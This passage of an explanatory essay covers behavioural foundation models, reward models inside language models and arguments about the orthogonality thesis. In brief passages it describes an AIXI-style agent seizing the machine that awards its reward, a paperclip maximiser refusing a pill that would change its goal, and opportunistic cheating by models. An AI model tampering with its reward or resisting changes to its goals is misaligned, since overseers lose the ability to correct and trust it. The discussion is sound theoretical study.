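For a building with 100 squares and four moves, *M* has 40,000 entries, and each policy needs its own *M*. Touati and Ollivier therefore approximate it by multiplying two short lists of numbers, *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) and *B*(*s′*). Roughly, *F* summarises where an action leads and *B* summarises how to reach a state. A third list, *z*, identifies both the goal and the policy for it. The method has three stages:

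1. The agent explores without any reward and learns *F* and *B* for many random values of *z*.
2. Somebody specifies a reward. The agent multiplies *B*(*s*) by the reward for each state in a sample of its experience and takes the average, which gives *z*. If the goal is a single state, *z* is just *B* of that state.
3. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest product *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*.

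If the approximation is exact, that product equals the action's true value under the agent's own policy. The policy therefore always picks the action with the highest value under its own value function, which is the condition for optimality.

The owner can also combine goals. To send the agent to one place while avoiding another, the owner subtracts a multiple of the second place's *B* from the first's. Adding the *B*s of two targets sends the agent to the nearer one. Touati and Ollivier showed examples of both in simulated environments, including mazes and the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

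The method works for "any reward" only if the lists are long enough. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers per list as there are pairs of states and actions, or 400 for the courier's building. With shorter lists, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the agent treats a reward as zero if it is uncorrelated with *B*. Shorter lists tend to lose fine detail first. In a small maze, an agent with lists of 25 numbers often stopped beside its goal.

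It is also unclear whether training reliably settles on a good answer, because *F* and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues tried the method in a world with three states and three actions, and it still had noticeable errors after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version learns visits only for the policy that collected the data. Its training is much more stable, but it improves on that policy only once. Even so, it scored higher than the original in eight of ten groups of simulated tasks, though several differences were small.

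Researchers call this kind of model a behavioural foundation model. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as one that gives near-optimal policies for any reward with little or no extra computation. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) replaces "any reward" with "a broad family of reward functions", which is easier to defend given Zheng and colleagues' proof. Both definitions concern a single environment.

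To calculate *z*, the agent also needs to be able to find out the reward for a sample of states. An owner who can only react to what the robot does hasn't supplied those rewards in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) notes that the agent must then act to discover its goal, and proposes using the model's own policies to explore. The agent can switch quickly once it knows the new goal, but discovering it may take longer.

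### The gap to single-goal agents

Zero-shot reinforcement learning is the general problem of performing well on a new reward immediately, after training without rewards. Touati and colleagues remark that it is easy if one ignores practicality, since one could list every possible reward to some precision and train a policy for each. This is like the courier's printed list, except that each entry is a whole policy instead of a single move.

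In 2022 they tested eleven more practical methods on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated two-legged body run or flip. They compared these with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which received the same recorded experience plus the rewards for one task. Forward-backward representations reached 81 percent of TD3's performance on average, and the best version of successor features reached 74 percent. The environments were small and deterministic. Since TD3 couldn't practise its task either, the figures don't compare these methods with an agent that learns one task by trial and error.

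Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues made that comparison in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), using Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body. Meta Motivo builds on forward-backward representations and also learns to move like the people in 8,902 recorded motions. Each competing method was trained separately for every reward, pose or motion.

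| Test | Single-task agents | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| Success at following 990 new motions | 94% | 83% | 84% |

On the 45 rewards, the smaller model achieved 61 percent of the single-task agents' performance, and the larger one achieved 72 percent. This suggests that larger models lose less performance by being flexible, but the larger model also had a different internal design, and the single-task agents seem to have stayed the same size.

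Part of the gap comes from the human recordings. Fifty people watched clips of the smaller model and TD3 and judged that the two succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often, but they considered Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 percent of cases and TD3 in 4 percent. The reward functions didn't reward natural movement, so TD3 could get more reward by moving strangely. Meta Motivo's bias toward movements like those in the recordings also makes it worse at goals that require very different ones, such as moving about on the ground. It also can't perceive its surroundings, so it can't navigate or handle objects.

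A planner that searched with the real simulator as its world model scored about 18 percent higher than the smaller model on the rewards, but it needed at least 30 minutes for an episode that lasts ten seconds in the simulation. Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds, about ten to compute *z* for the new goal and two to act. TD3 scored highest but needed a new training run for each new goal.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, put a similar model on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. An operator can give it a reward, a pose or a motion to follow without retraining it. In simulation, an idealised version with complete information and fixed physics averaged 299 points on the reward tests. The version for the real robot, which must rely on the robot's own sensors and handle variations in properties such as friction, averaged 222. If the first attempt at a pose isn't good enough, the system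 can try several values of *z* in the simulator to find a better one. So it may still do some planning when accuracy matters, but it searches over goals instead of sequences of movements.

More recently, researchers have looked for ways to train with less compute and better ways to calculate *z*. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results from features that the agent learns mainly by predicting what happens next. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) criticises the usual practice of choosing the *z* that best fits the reward across all states. If only one square out of 100 has a reward, the fit can be accurate on the other 99 and still miss the reward.

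### Policies that take a destination

A goal-conditioned policy is a simpler design that takes a target, such as a room number or a picture of the desired state, along with its observations. A language model's prompt is a loosely similar input. The agent practises with many targets, and a method called hindsight experience replay lets it learn from failures too. If the courier sets out for room 12 and ends up in room 8, the method counts the trip as a success for room 8. In Touati and Ollivier's Ms. Pac-Man experiment, a goal-conditioned agent learned nothing until they added this method. It then did about as well as their own agent at reaching places on the screen.

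But the agent's designers have to choose the family of goals before training. An agent that has learned to reach any single room can't accept "the nearer of rooms 3 and 12" or "room 12, but avoid the wet floor". They could train it on such requests too, but it would then have a larger family of goals to practise.

Agents limited to a narrower range of goals don't necessarily perform as well as single-goal agents. In Tirinzoni and colleagues' tests, the best goal-conditioned agent reached 44 percent of the poses, slightly fewer than the smaller Meta Motivo, but scored 91 percent at following new motions, against Meta Motivo's 83. Zheng and colleagues found a clearer advantage for specialised methods in a task with a robot arm and a cube. HILP, which learns distances between states, scored 30, while their own method scored 3 and the original forward-backward method scored 2.

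### Is the goal input a reward model?

An agent with successor features has an explicit reward model. The feature definitions and the weights together score any step, and an engineer can find the weights and replace them. Its runtime orthogonality covers any goal that can be expressed as a weighting of the chosen features. Applying a new weighting takes very little computation, but the agent may perform badly if it has never learned a policy for a similar one. Each additional policy requires training and memory.

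Li and colleagues show that in the forward-backward design, each *z* corresponds to a definite reward function, φ(*s*) · *z*, where the features φ come from *B*. The goal is therefore explicit, in that one can locate it, replace it and calculate the score it gives any state. But the agent pursues the reward that *z* encodes, which may differ from the one its owner wrote down. The vector *z* also doesn't contain everything that affects the robot's choices. Li and colleagues trained the policy with penalties for things like pushing a joint to its limit, and with a reward for human-like movement. These preferences are in the policy's weights, so changing *z* doesn't remove them. Of the three designs, this one offers the widest choice of goals. Each new goal takes a few seconds of computation, and in the tests so far the agent has earned roughly 15 to 40 percent less reward than a specialist.

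A goal-conditioned policy needs no explicit reward model when it acts. Its input specifies a destination, not a reward, and the rule that gave a point for arriving was used only in training. The courier can still go to room 3 on one trip and room 12 on the next. Runtime orthogonality over a limited family of goals therefore requires some replaceable representation of the goal, but not an explicit reward model.

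None of the three is fully factored. The planning courier can replace its floor plan as easily as its destination, but the other designs mix what the agent knows about the building with what it has learned to do there. When a corridor closes, these agents may need retraining for every goal.

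## Do language models contain reward models?

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It is therefore a policy, with the text so far as its observation and the next token as its action. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the text.

Some of these agents are highly capable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. This figure measures only whether the agent finishes tasks, not how it chooses its actions. The agent might score outcomes internally or might have learned good responses that need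 no scoring. It might also rely on a scorer outside the network, such as software tests that it runs after every change to a program.

### Where reward enters

Training starts without any reward. The developers adjust the network's weights to make each actual next token in a huge amount of text more probable. They then usually do the same with a smaller collection of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

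Reward enters at the next stage. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a separate reward model to give the better answer a higher score. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is

σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)),

so scores of 2 and 1 predict a preference of 73 percent. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward instead, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

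The finished language model doesn't need the reward model or the checker to run. In ordinary use, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a sampling procedure picks a token, and the cycle repeats.

Some systems use a scorer when they answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes using a reward model to discard poor answers, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) mentions searches guided by one. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi) builds on a method that trains a value function on the network's internal activity and uses it to edit that activity while the model is writing. If we count the added scorer as part of the agent, these agents have an explicit internal reward model that an engineer can replace. It may not be very good, because according to *Reward Models Identify Consistency,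 Not Causality* (2025), current reward models score solutions more on whether they have the right logical structure than on whether their steps are correct.

Companies with closed models mostly don't publish how those models work, so outsiders often can't tell whether a product selects among several drafts in this way. Nearly all experiments on internal representations use smaller models with public weights. Even with full access, researchers are a long way from fully understanding the complex behaviour of the most powerful models, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* acknowledges.

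### The implicit reward in preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on human preferences without building a reward model first. They started from the usual reinforcement learning stage, in which β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. For any reward function *r*, the best possible policy at this stage is

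π(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a complete answer, and *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The first term compares the trained model's probability for the answer with the reference model's. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability, this term is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.069. Computing the second term would require a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

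The method therefore puts the difference between two first terms into the formula for human preferences and trains the language model directly. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The difference in reward is then 0.139, which predicts a preference of only 53.5 percent. To predict a preference of 90 percent, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Because the probability of a long answer is the product of many token probabilities, a relative change of about 12 percent per token is enough for answers of 200 tokens.

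The paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and anyone with both sets of weights can indeed calculate the first term for any answer. But the finished agent doesn't calculate it, and usually couldn't, because the reference model isn't part of the agent. The formula also gives a reward for any two language models that assign some probability to every answer, even if neither was trained on preferences. The reward is implicit, like the penalty of −1 per move that an observer can work out from the courier's value table, and there is no separate part for an engineer to replace.

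An implicit reward is more informative if it stays accurate in new cases. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer. An explicit model's score for an unfamiliar answer depends largely on the network's internal representation of that answer. An implicit model's score depends more on the specific tokens, so a good answer in different words may score too low.

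### A reward model in every language model?

Direct preference optimisation still needs preference data. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model.

Their proof uses the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. One form of inverse reinforcement learning looks for values *Q* that make an expert's recorded choices as probable as possible, assuming that the expert picks higher-valued actions more often according to a fixed formula. Next-token training looks for logits that make the recorded text as probable as possible, and the formula is the same. The logits are therefore a valid solution for *Q*. The reward for a token is its *Q* minus the value of the text that results from adding it, which works out as

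*r*(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − *V*(*s′*),

where *s* is the text before the token, *s′* is the text after it, *V* is a value computed from the logits, and α sets how strictly the expert follows the values. Over a whole answer the *V* terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the prompt. The total is α times the logarithm of the answer's probability, plus a constant.

So this reward model gives higher scores to answers that the language model assigns higher probability. With α = 1, an answer a hundred times as probable as another scores 4.6 points higher. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) had already connected next-token training with this kind of inverse reinforcement learning, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

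The mathematics is sound, but it establishes less about the agent than the claim suggests. By the same argument, a printed table of next-token probabilities would contain a reward model, since the logarithm of each entry can serve as its logit. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the proof also assumes the training text comes from a nearly optimal expert. Ordinary web text meets that assumption only if the expert's goal is to produce ordinary web text. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that repeats it half the time may be an excellent predictor, but the reward derived from its probabilities is as high for the misconception as for the truth.

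Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward from behaviour alone, so they instead prove a limit on the error in the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another. The limit is α*H*ε/2, where *H* is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1, *H* = 200 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1. No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative for answers of ordinary length unless the model copies the expert extremely accurately.

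The tests were more encouraging. Li and colleagues used the log-probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to decide which of two answers was better. On a benchmark called RM-Bench, this method averaged 70.2 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four models trained on preferences. It scored 84.7 percent on chat but only 53.2 percent on code, slightly better than chance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's developers had trained it on preferences as well as next-token prediction, so this test doesn't isolate what next-token training produces.

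In another experiment, they trained a mathematics model further, using a frozen copy of it as the reward model. The trained model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, so the model's own probabilities evidently contained a useful training signal. But the frozen copy was outside the agent during training, and the agent didn't need it afterwards.

### Predictions of success inside the network

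Researchers can also look for something like a reward model in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually train a probe, a small model that reads a particular quantity from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the more important test is whether changing the activations changes the network's behaviour.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on a layer of a language model's activations to predict whether the model would eventually answer a problem correctly. At each token before the last, the probe learned to match its own prediction at the next token. At the last token, it learned to match the result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probe worked about as well when they kept only its most important inputs, less than 1 percent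 of the activations in the layer. They call these inputs value neurons, and found them in Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

To test whether the network uses them, Xu and colleagues set 1 percent of the numbers in one layer to zero and gave the model a set of mathematics problems. The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained with reinforcement learning, normally solved 75.2 percent of the problems. The last column shows the effect of removing numbers selected by Wanda, an established method for pruning networks.

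| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered the model's score on another set of mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent, but hardly changed its scores on two tests of factual recall.

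These effects are large, but Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary. Some of the value neurons hold unusually large numbers, so removing them may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to value. Different probes may also select different neurons. And the experiment damages the model's ability without redirecting its choices. A more direct test would be to raise the value of a particular step. If the neurons work like the courier's value table, the model should then choose that step more often.

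The probe reads the model's forecast of success at a task that the researchers chose. This forecast doesn't show that the model cares about succeeding, just as a student can know that an exam is going badly without caring about the result. Xu and colleagues also found neurons whose activity follows changes in the forecast, rising when the model makes unexpected progress and falling when it makes a mistake. They call these dopamine neurons and use their activity to guide a search in which an outside program chooses among possible solutions.

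Other researchers have found similar information in models. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studies a model that reasons in internal states instead of words, and reports that a trained classifier can read reward signals from those states. Classifiers also performed well when trained on the internal states of the ordinary language models OLMo, Llama and Mistral. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues tested four families of models on tasks that included judging the quality of texts. Their probes gave better judgements than the models did when asked directly. The models' answers evidently didn't use all the evaluative information the models contained, so finding such information in a model doesn't establish that it controls what the model does.

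### Consistent preferences

A forecast of success is different from a preference between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to every outcome. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance *v*, and the predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

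Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(*vₓ* + *vᵧ*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three options, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

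This is good evidence for an implicit utility function, since a short description predicts many choices. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. But Mazeika and colleagues didn't report changing that activity to see whether the choices changed. They proposed changing a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, but by further training rather than by replacing a part of the model.

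As models got larger, their preferences also became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this comes from overlapping training data. A network trained on millions of opinions may simply have learned how people tend to rank these outcomes.

If the preferences guide an agent, they should affect more than its answers to questions about them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) tests this. The models had consistent preferences that reliably predicted the advice they gave, but the link with performance was much weaker. One model showed the opposite pattern, two showed no significant relationship, and in complex agent tasks there was no evidence that preferences affected performance at all. A model can evidently have stable preferences about outcomes and still perform equally well when working toward the ones it ranks low.

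*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (ICML 2026) comes closer to finding a preference that affects what a model does. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained probes to predict the choices from the network's activity. They found a direction in that activity that tracks how much the model prefers a task, even when a new prompt changes its preferences.

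Pushing Gemma's activity along this direction changed its choices. An earlier account of the work, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes the effect as weak but statistically significant. The later paper makes the stronger claim that the direction controls the choice between two tasks. The direction also worked for other personas. A probe trained on the helpful assistant could predict and steer the choices of an evil persona whose preferences tended to be the opposite.

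Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that the network uses a reward model. The result suggests that the personas share one way of representing "I prefer this task", while something else determines which tasks get a high score. An engineer who has found the direction can make a task more or less attractive without having the rule that assigns the scores. The paper reports the steering result only for Gemma, and choosing between two tasks is much simpler than choosing the steps of a long project.

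### Lookup tables of shallow circuits

The March 2026 LessWrong post *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* suggests how a model could be capable without agent structure. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as those of early 2026 would pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost impossible to control. The models didn't seem to behave that way, so the author looked for another explanation of their abilities.

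A network produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many computations it can do in sequence. The author doubts that this leaves room for a general search over a world model. Instead, the network may contain a huge number of short procedures, or circuits, and select those that fit the text so far. Circuits can work in sequence because each one outputs text that others can use. The author estimates that a token carries only about ten bits of information, which would make it hard to pass a complicated plan from one step to the next.

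On this account, most of the optimisation happened in training, and the finished model recognises situations instead of comparing outcomes. The author's evidence is informal. Models seemed to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and their cheating seemed opportunistic and not part of a larger plan. These impressions come from models that predate the post, and the author considers the reply that more capable models will become the agents people expected.

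The main difficulty, which the author acknowledges, is that a model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which allows far more steps in sequence. Even at ten bits per token, a 10,000-token chain carries about 100,000 bits. The author leaves open how much of the argument still holds. Readers added that when the network produces later tokens, it can use the internal states it computed for the earlier words as well as the words themselves. Others pointed out that people have small short-term memories and often rely on shallow habits, yet can still reason and plan by combining simple thoughts. Simple circuits can in principle be combined into almost any program, including one that searches.

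*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) predicts that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. The essay's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. The chess network that played much worse when the back-row pieces started in unusual positions fits this prediction. *Against LLM Reductionism*, however, cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use internal representations of the world.

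Even if the shallow-circuits account is correct, some of the circuits could score things, and Gemma's preference direction might belong to one of them. But the account makes it less likely that the agent uses a single reward model in every decision.

### Goals in a prompt

People usually give a language-model agent its goal in words. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, explains why this might work for almost any goal. To predict the next move in a chess game, a model has to predict what a player who wants to win would do, and to continue a story about a miser, it has to predict what a miser would do. Next-token training scores these predictions the same way, whatever the character wants. Janus concludes that a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any skill level up to the limit of its own ability.

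The essay distinguishes the objective used to train the predictor from the objectives of the characters it imitates. A predictor imitating a miser doesn't need to want what the miser wants. But this describes what such a model can do, not how it does it. A network could imitate the miser by working out which outcomes a miser prefers, or by reproducing patterns from many stories about misers.

If an engineer changes "take the post to room 12" to "take the post to room 3", the model pursues a different goal within seconds, with the same weights. This is runtime orthogonality over the goals the model can understand and pursue competently. The range is far wider than for a goal-conditioned policy that accepts only room numbers, since a prompt can include conditions, exceptions and priorities. The prompt can also change how the model evaluates. When Li and colleagues used a model's probabilities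 to compare answers to academic questions, the choices were right 77 percent of the time with a prompt that described academic preferences, but only 30 percent of the time with a prompt for entertainment.

The range of goals is still limited. A goal that no text describes may be hard to convey, and if *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* is right, the model will perform badly when the goal requires unusual actions. A reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that models are most flexible before developers train them with rewards for outcomes, though some of that flexibility probably remains afterward.

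Reinforcement learning also leaves preferences in the weights, and a prompt may not override them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, much as the humanoid robot's makers trained its policy to avoid pushing a joint to its limit. An engineer can change the destination by editing one word of the prompt, but may have to retrain the model or intervene in its internal activity to remove a refusal reliably.

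## Does the orthogonality thesis depend on a separate goal component?

A language model can take a new goal from its prompt while its weights keep other preferences, so it doesn't closely resemble a machine with a world model, a planner and a replaceable reward model. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis doesn't require such a machine, so this difference doesn't undermine it, though its defenders often use machines with a replaceable goal as examples. The strong form is harder to judge.

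### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom argued for the thesis partly by pointing out how few kinds of mind we know. A member of a social species may resent free riders or care about its reputation, but an artificial mind needn't care about either. He also thought the thesis could be true even if David Hume was wrong that beliefs alone can't motivate action. The thesis would hold as long as an intelligent agent could have standing desires strong enough to override its other motives. Such desires could be anywhere in the agent and take any form.

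Armstrong gave a longer argument in 2013, starting with idealised agents. If we can measure whether an agent has achieved a goal, we can define a reward signal for achieving it. AIXI, one such agent, maximises whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could. But no computer could run AIXI, and its computable variants need impractically large amounts of computation.

This first step is somewhat weak because AIXI pursues the reward signal rather than the goal the signal is meant to measure. An AIXI that gets a point for each paperclip would presumably take over the machine that awards the points as readily as it would make paperclips. Armstrong sets aside the problems of measuring a goal. He also describes a second ideal agent, an enormous computer outside the universe that predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside the universe. This is closer to what he needs,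 because the computer predicts the events themselves.

He then imagines asking an ideal agent of this kind to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. The ideal agent would produce the most effective design possible. He argues that it doesn't matter if the ideal agent itself is impossible, because the agent it designs could exist. The design could take any form, such as a planner with a written score, a huge policy network or something nobody has thought of.

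However, the best physically possible agent for some goal might still be bad at achieving it, and a sceptic could say that this is the point in dispute. Armstrong responds that the sceptic would have to believe that no society could design an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years and vast resources, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one. The sceptic would also have to believe that even a rich and highly motivated society couldn't achieve the goal itself.

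The first claim on Armstrong's list is that no such agent can exist. He admits that most of the others follow from it and only illustrate how strong it is. The last claim is the most useful because we have some relevant experience. People will do almost any job for enough money, and a pointless job doesn't make them less clever.

Armstrong's argument about agents with roughly human ability starts with a program that has a written utility function. The thesis is trivially true of such a program, since its programmers could write a different function. But neural networks, evolved programs and people don't have a clear, separate utility function, so he then argues for the thesis without assuming one. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Anyone who could build a human-like AI could presumably give it any of these goals, and training could push them further.

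To reach stranger goals, Armstrong combines two programs. The first has survival as its main goal. The second checks whether the first is making progress towards some other goal, such as making paperclips, and punishes or erases it if not. The checker is a separate goal component that Armstrong has added to an agent without one. But he suggests that if the first program is anything like a human being, it will soon adopt the goal as its own, and the checker will no longer be necessary.

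For superintelligent agents, he uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. The pair has the same structure as the planning courier, with the Oracle as its world model. Someone who thinks that no highly capable system can keep prediction separate from its goals would have to deny that an Oracle is possible.

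Armstrong therefore uses separate goal components to construct examples. An example is enough to show that an agent is possible, but it doesn't imply that other agents work the same way. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it.

### Why Arbital's agents have a slot for the goal

Arbital's entry claims that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent for every tractable goal. A design such as AIXI-tl can exclude most goals without refuting this. Yet the agents that the entry offers as proof do have an open slot for the goal. In a simplified version, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

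Σ *P*(*w*) *U*(π, *w*),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability of a possible world *w*, and *U*(π, *w*) scores what would happen if the agent followed π in that world. *U* can be any function, so the formula describes a paperclip maximiser as easily as an agent that protects life.

A separate goal component is convenient for proving a result about every goal, because we can leave the goal as a variable and do the proof once. We can then remove the component. Suppose we set the planning courier's score to room 12, work out the best move for every situation in advance, print the list of moves and delete the score. A robot that follows the list reaches room 12 from anywhere, which is Armstrong's informal test for having that goal. If we do the same for room 3, we have two agents with different goals and no separate goal component in either.

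The formula does refute some sweeping claims, such as the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must come to value life. An agent of this class with a score for paperclips is a counterexample. But these agents are larger than their environments and use enormous computation. According to Arbital, as of early 2017, the versions that could reason about themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of size *n* took exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps, size 5 would take about 4.3 billion steps and size 10 about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

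Arbital answers that nobody has a reason to think agents that protect life can be efficient but agents that make paperclips can't. This is a fair challenge to a sceptic, but it isn't evidence that both can be efficient. Christiano remarked in the discussion that we can't infer anything about efficiency from the fact that unbounded agents can have any goal.

Another of Arbital's arguments is that the space of possible minds is huge. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. In the same discussion, Anton Geraschenko compared this to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many numbers. A theorem rules that out, and another theorem might show that high intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Someone replied that the size of the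 space is only meant to loosen people's assumptions about what an AI will want, and that the later arguments on the page are stronger.

One of those later arguments concerns reflective stability, which means that an agent would keep its goal even if it could change it. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to more deaths, which he doesn't want. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that would make it kind, because it would expect fewer paperclips to result. Geraschenko objected that this might show that agents try to keep their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

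*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent that gives up its goal doesn't fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Even if this is right about what rationality requires, an agent that ranks actions by how many paperclips it predicts they will produce would still rank the pill low, because it ranks them before taking the pill. The objection is more troubling for an agent that follows a learned policy without ranking predicted outcomes, since nothing guarantees that it would refuse the pill. The argument from reflective stability therefore depends on some internal evaluation, although the claim that agents with varied goals can exist does not.

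### One agent for every goal, or one for each?

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge describes the thesis as the assumption that one can cleanly separate an AI's goals from its core intelligence. A reply in a discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* objects that he has reversed the order of two claims:

- For every goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it.
- There is a possible agent that can pursue every goal.

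These correspond to design orthogonality and runtime orthogonality. The thesis, as Bostrom and Arbital state it, is the first claim.

Agents with different goals don't need to share any parts or know the same things. With the same amount of computation, an agent that wants paperclips will probably learn more about metals and less about arithmetic than one that wants prime numbers. Both agents can exist, even though their goals have shaped their world models and an engineer couldn't simply exchange the goals and expect both agents to work well.

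In a hypothetical example from the same reply, engineers swap parts between a simple factory controller and a clever, friendly AI, and find that no combination is dangerous. A clever factory controller built another way could still be dangerous.

Millidge's observation that a policy learned for one reward may fail for another is therefore no threat to the weak form. It is more relevant to the strong form, which says that an agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. One natural way to make this precise uses the length of the agent's program:

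length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

Suppose general planning machinery takes a million bits, one goal takes 200 and another takes 300. The two agents should then take about 1,000,200 and 1,000,300 bits. They would have these lengths if they shared the planning machinery and differed only in a replaceable goal component. Two different programs of those lengths would also satisfy the formula, so the strong form doesn't require the component either. But without one, there is no general way to turn a good agent with one goal into an equally good agent with another, so defenders need some other reason to expect that every goal has a good design.

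### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) that the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't generally divide into values that stay fixed and beliefs that improve. Greater intelligence usually changes values too, but not so much that all agents end up with the same ones.

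Her first argument concerns agents with limited computation. Perfect expected-utility maximisation is intractable in a complicated world, so an agent of low intelligence will usually have beliefs and preferences that are far from consistent. A highly intelligent agent will tend to be more consistent, partly because others could exploit its inconsistencies. We can therefore infer something about an agent's values from its intelligence.

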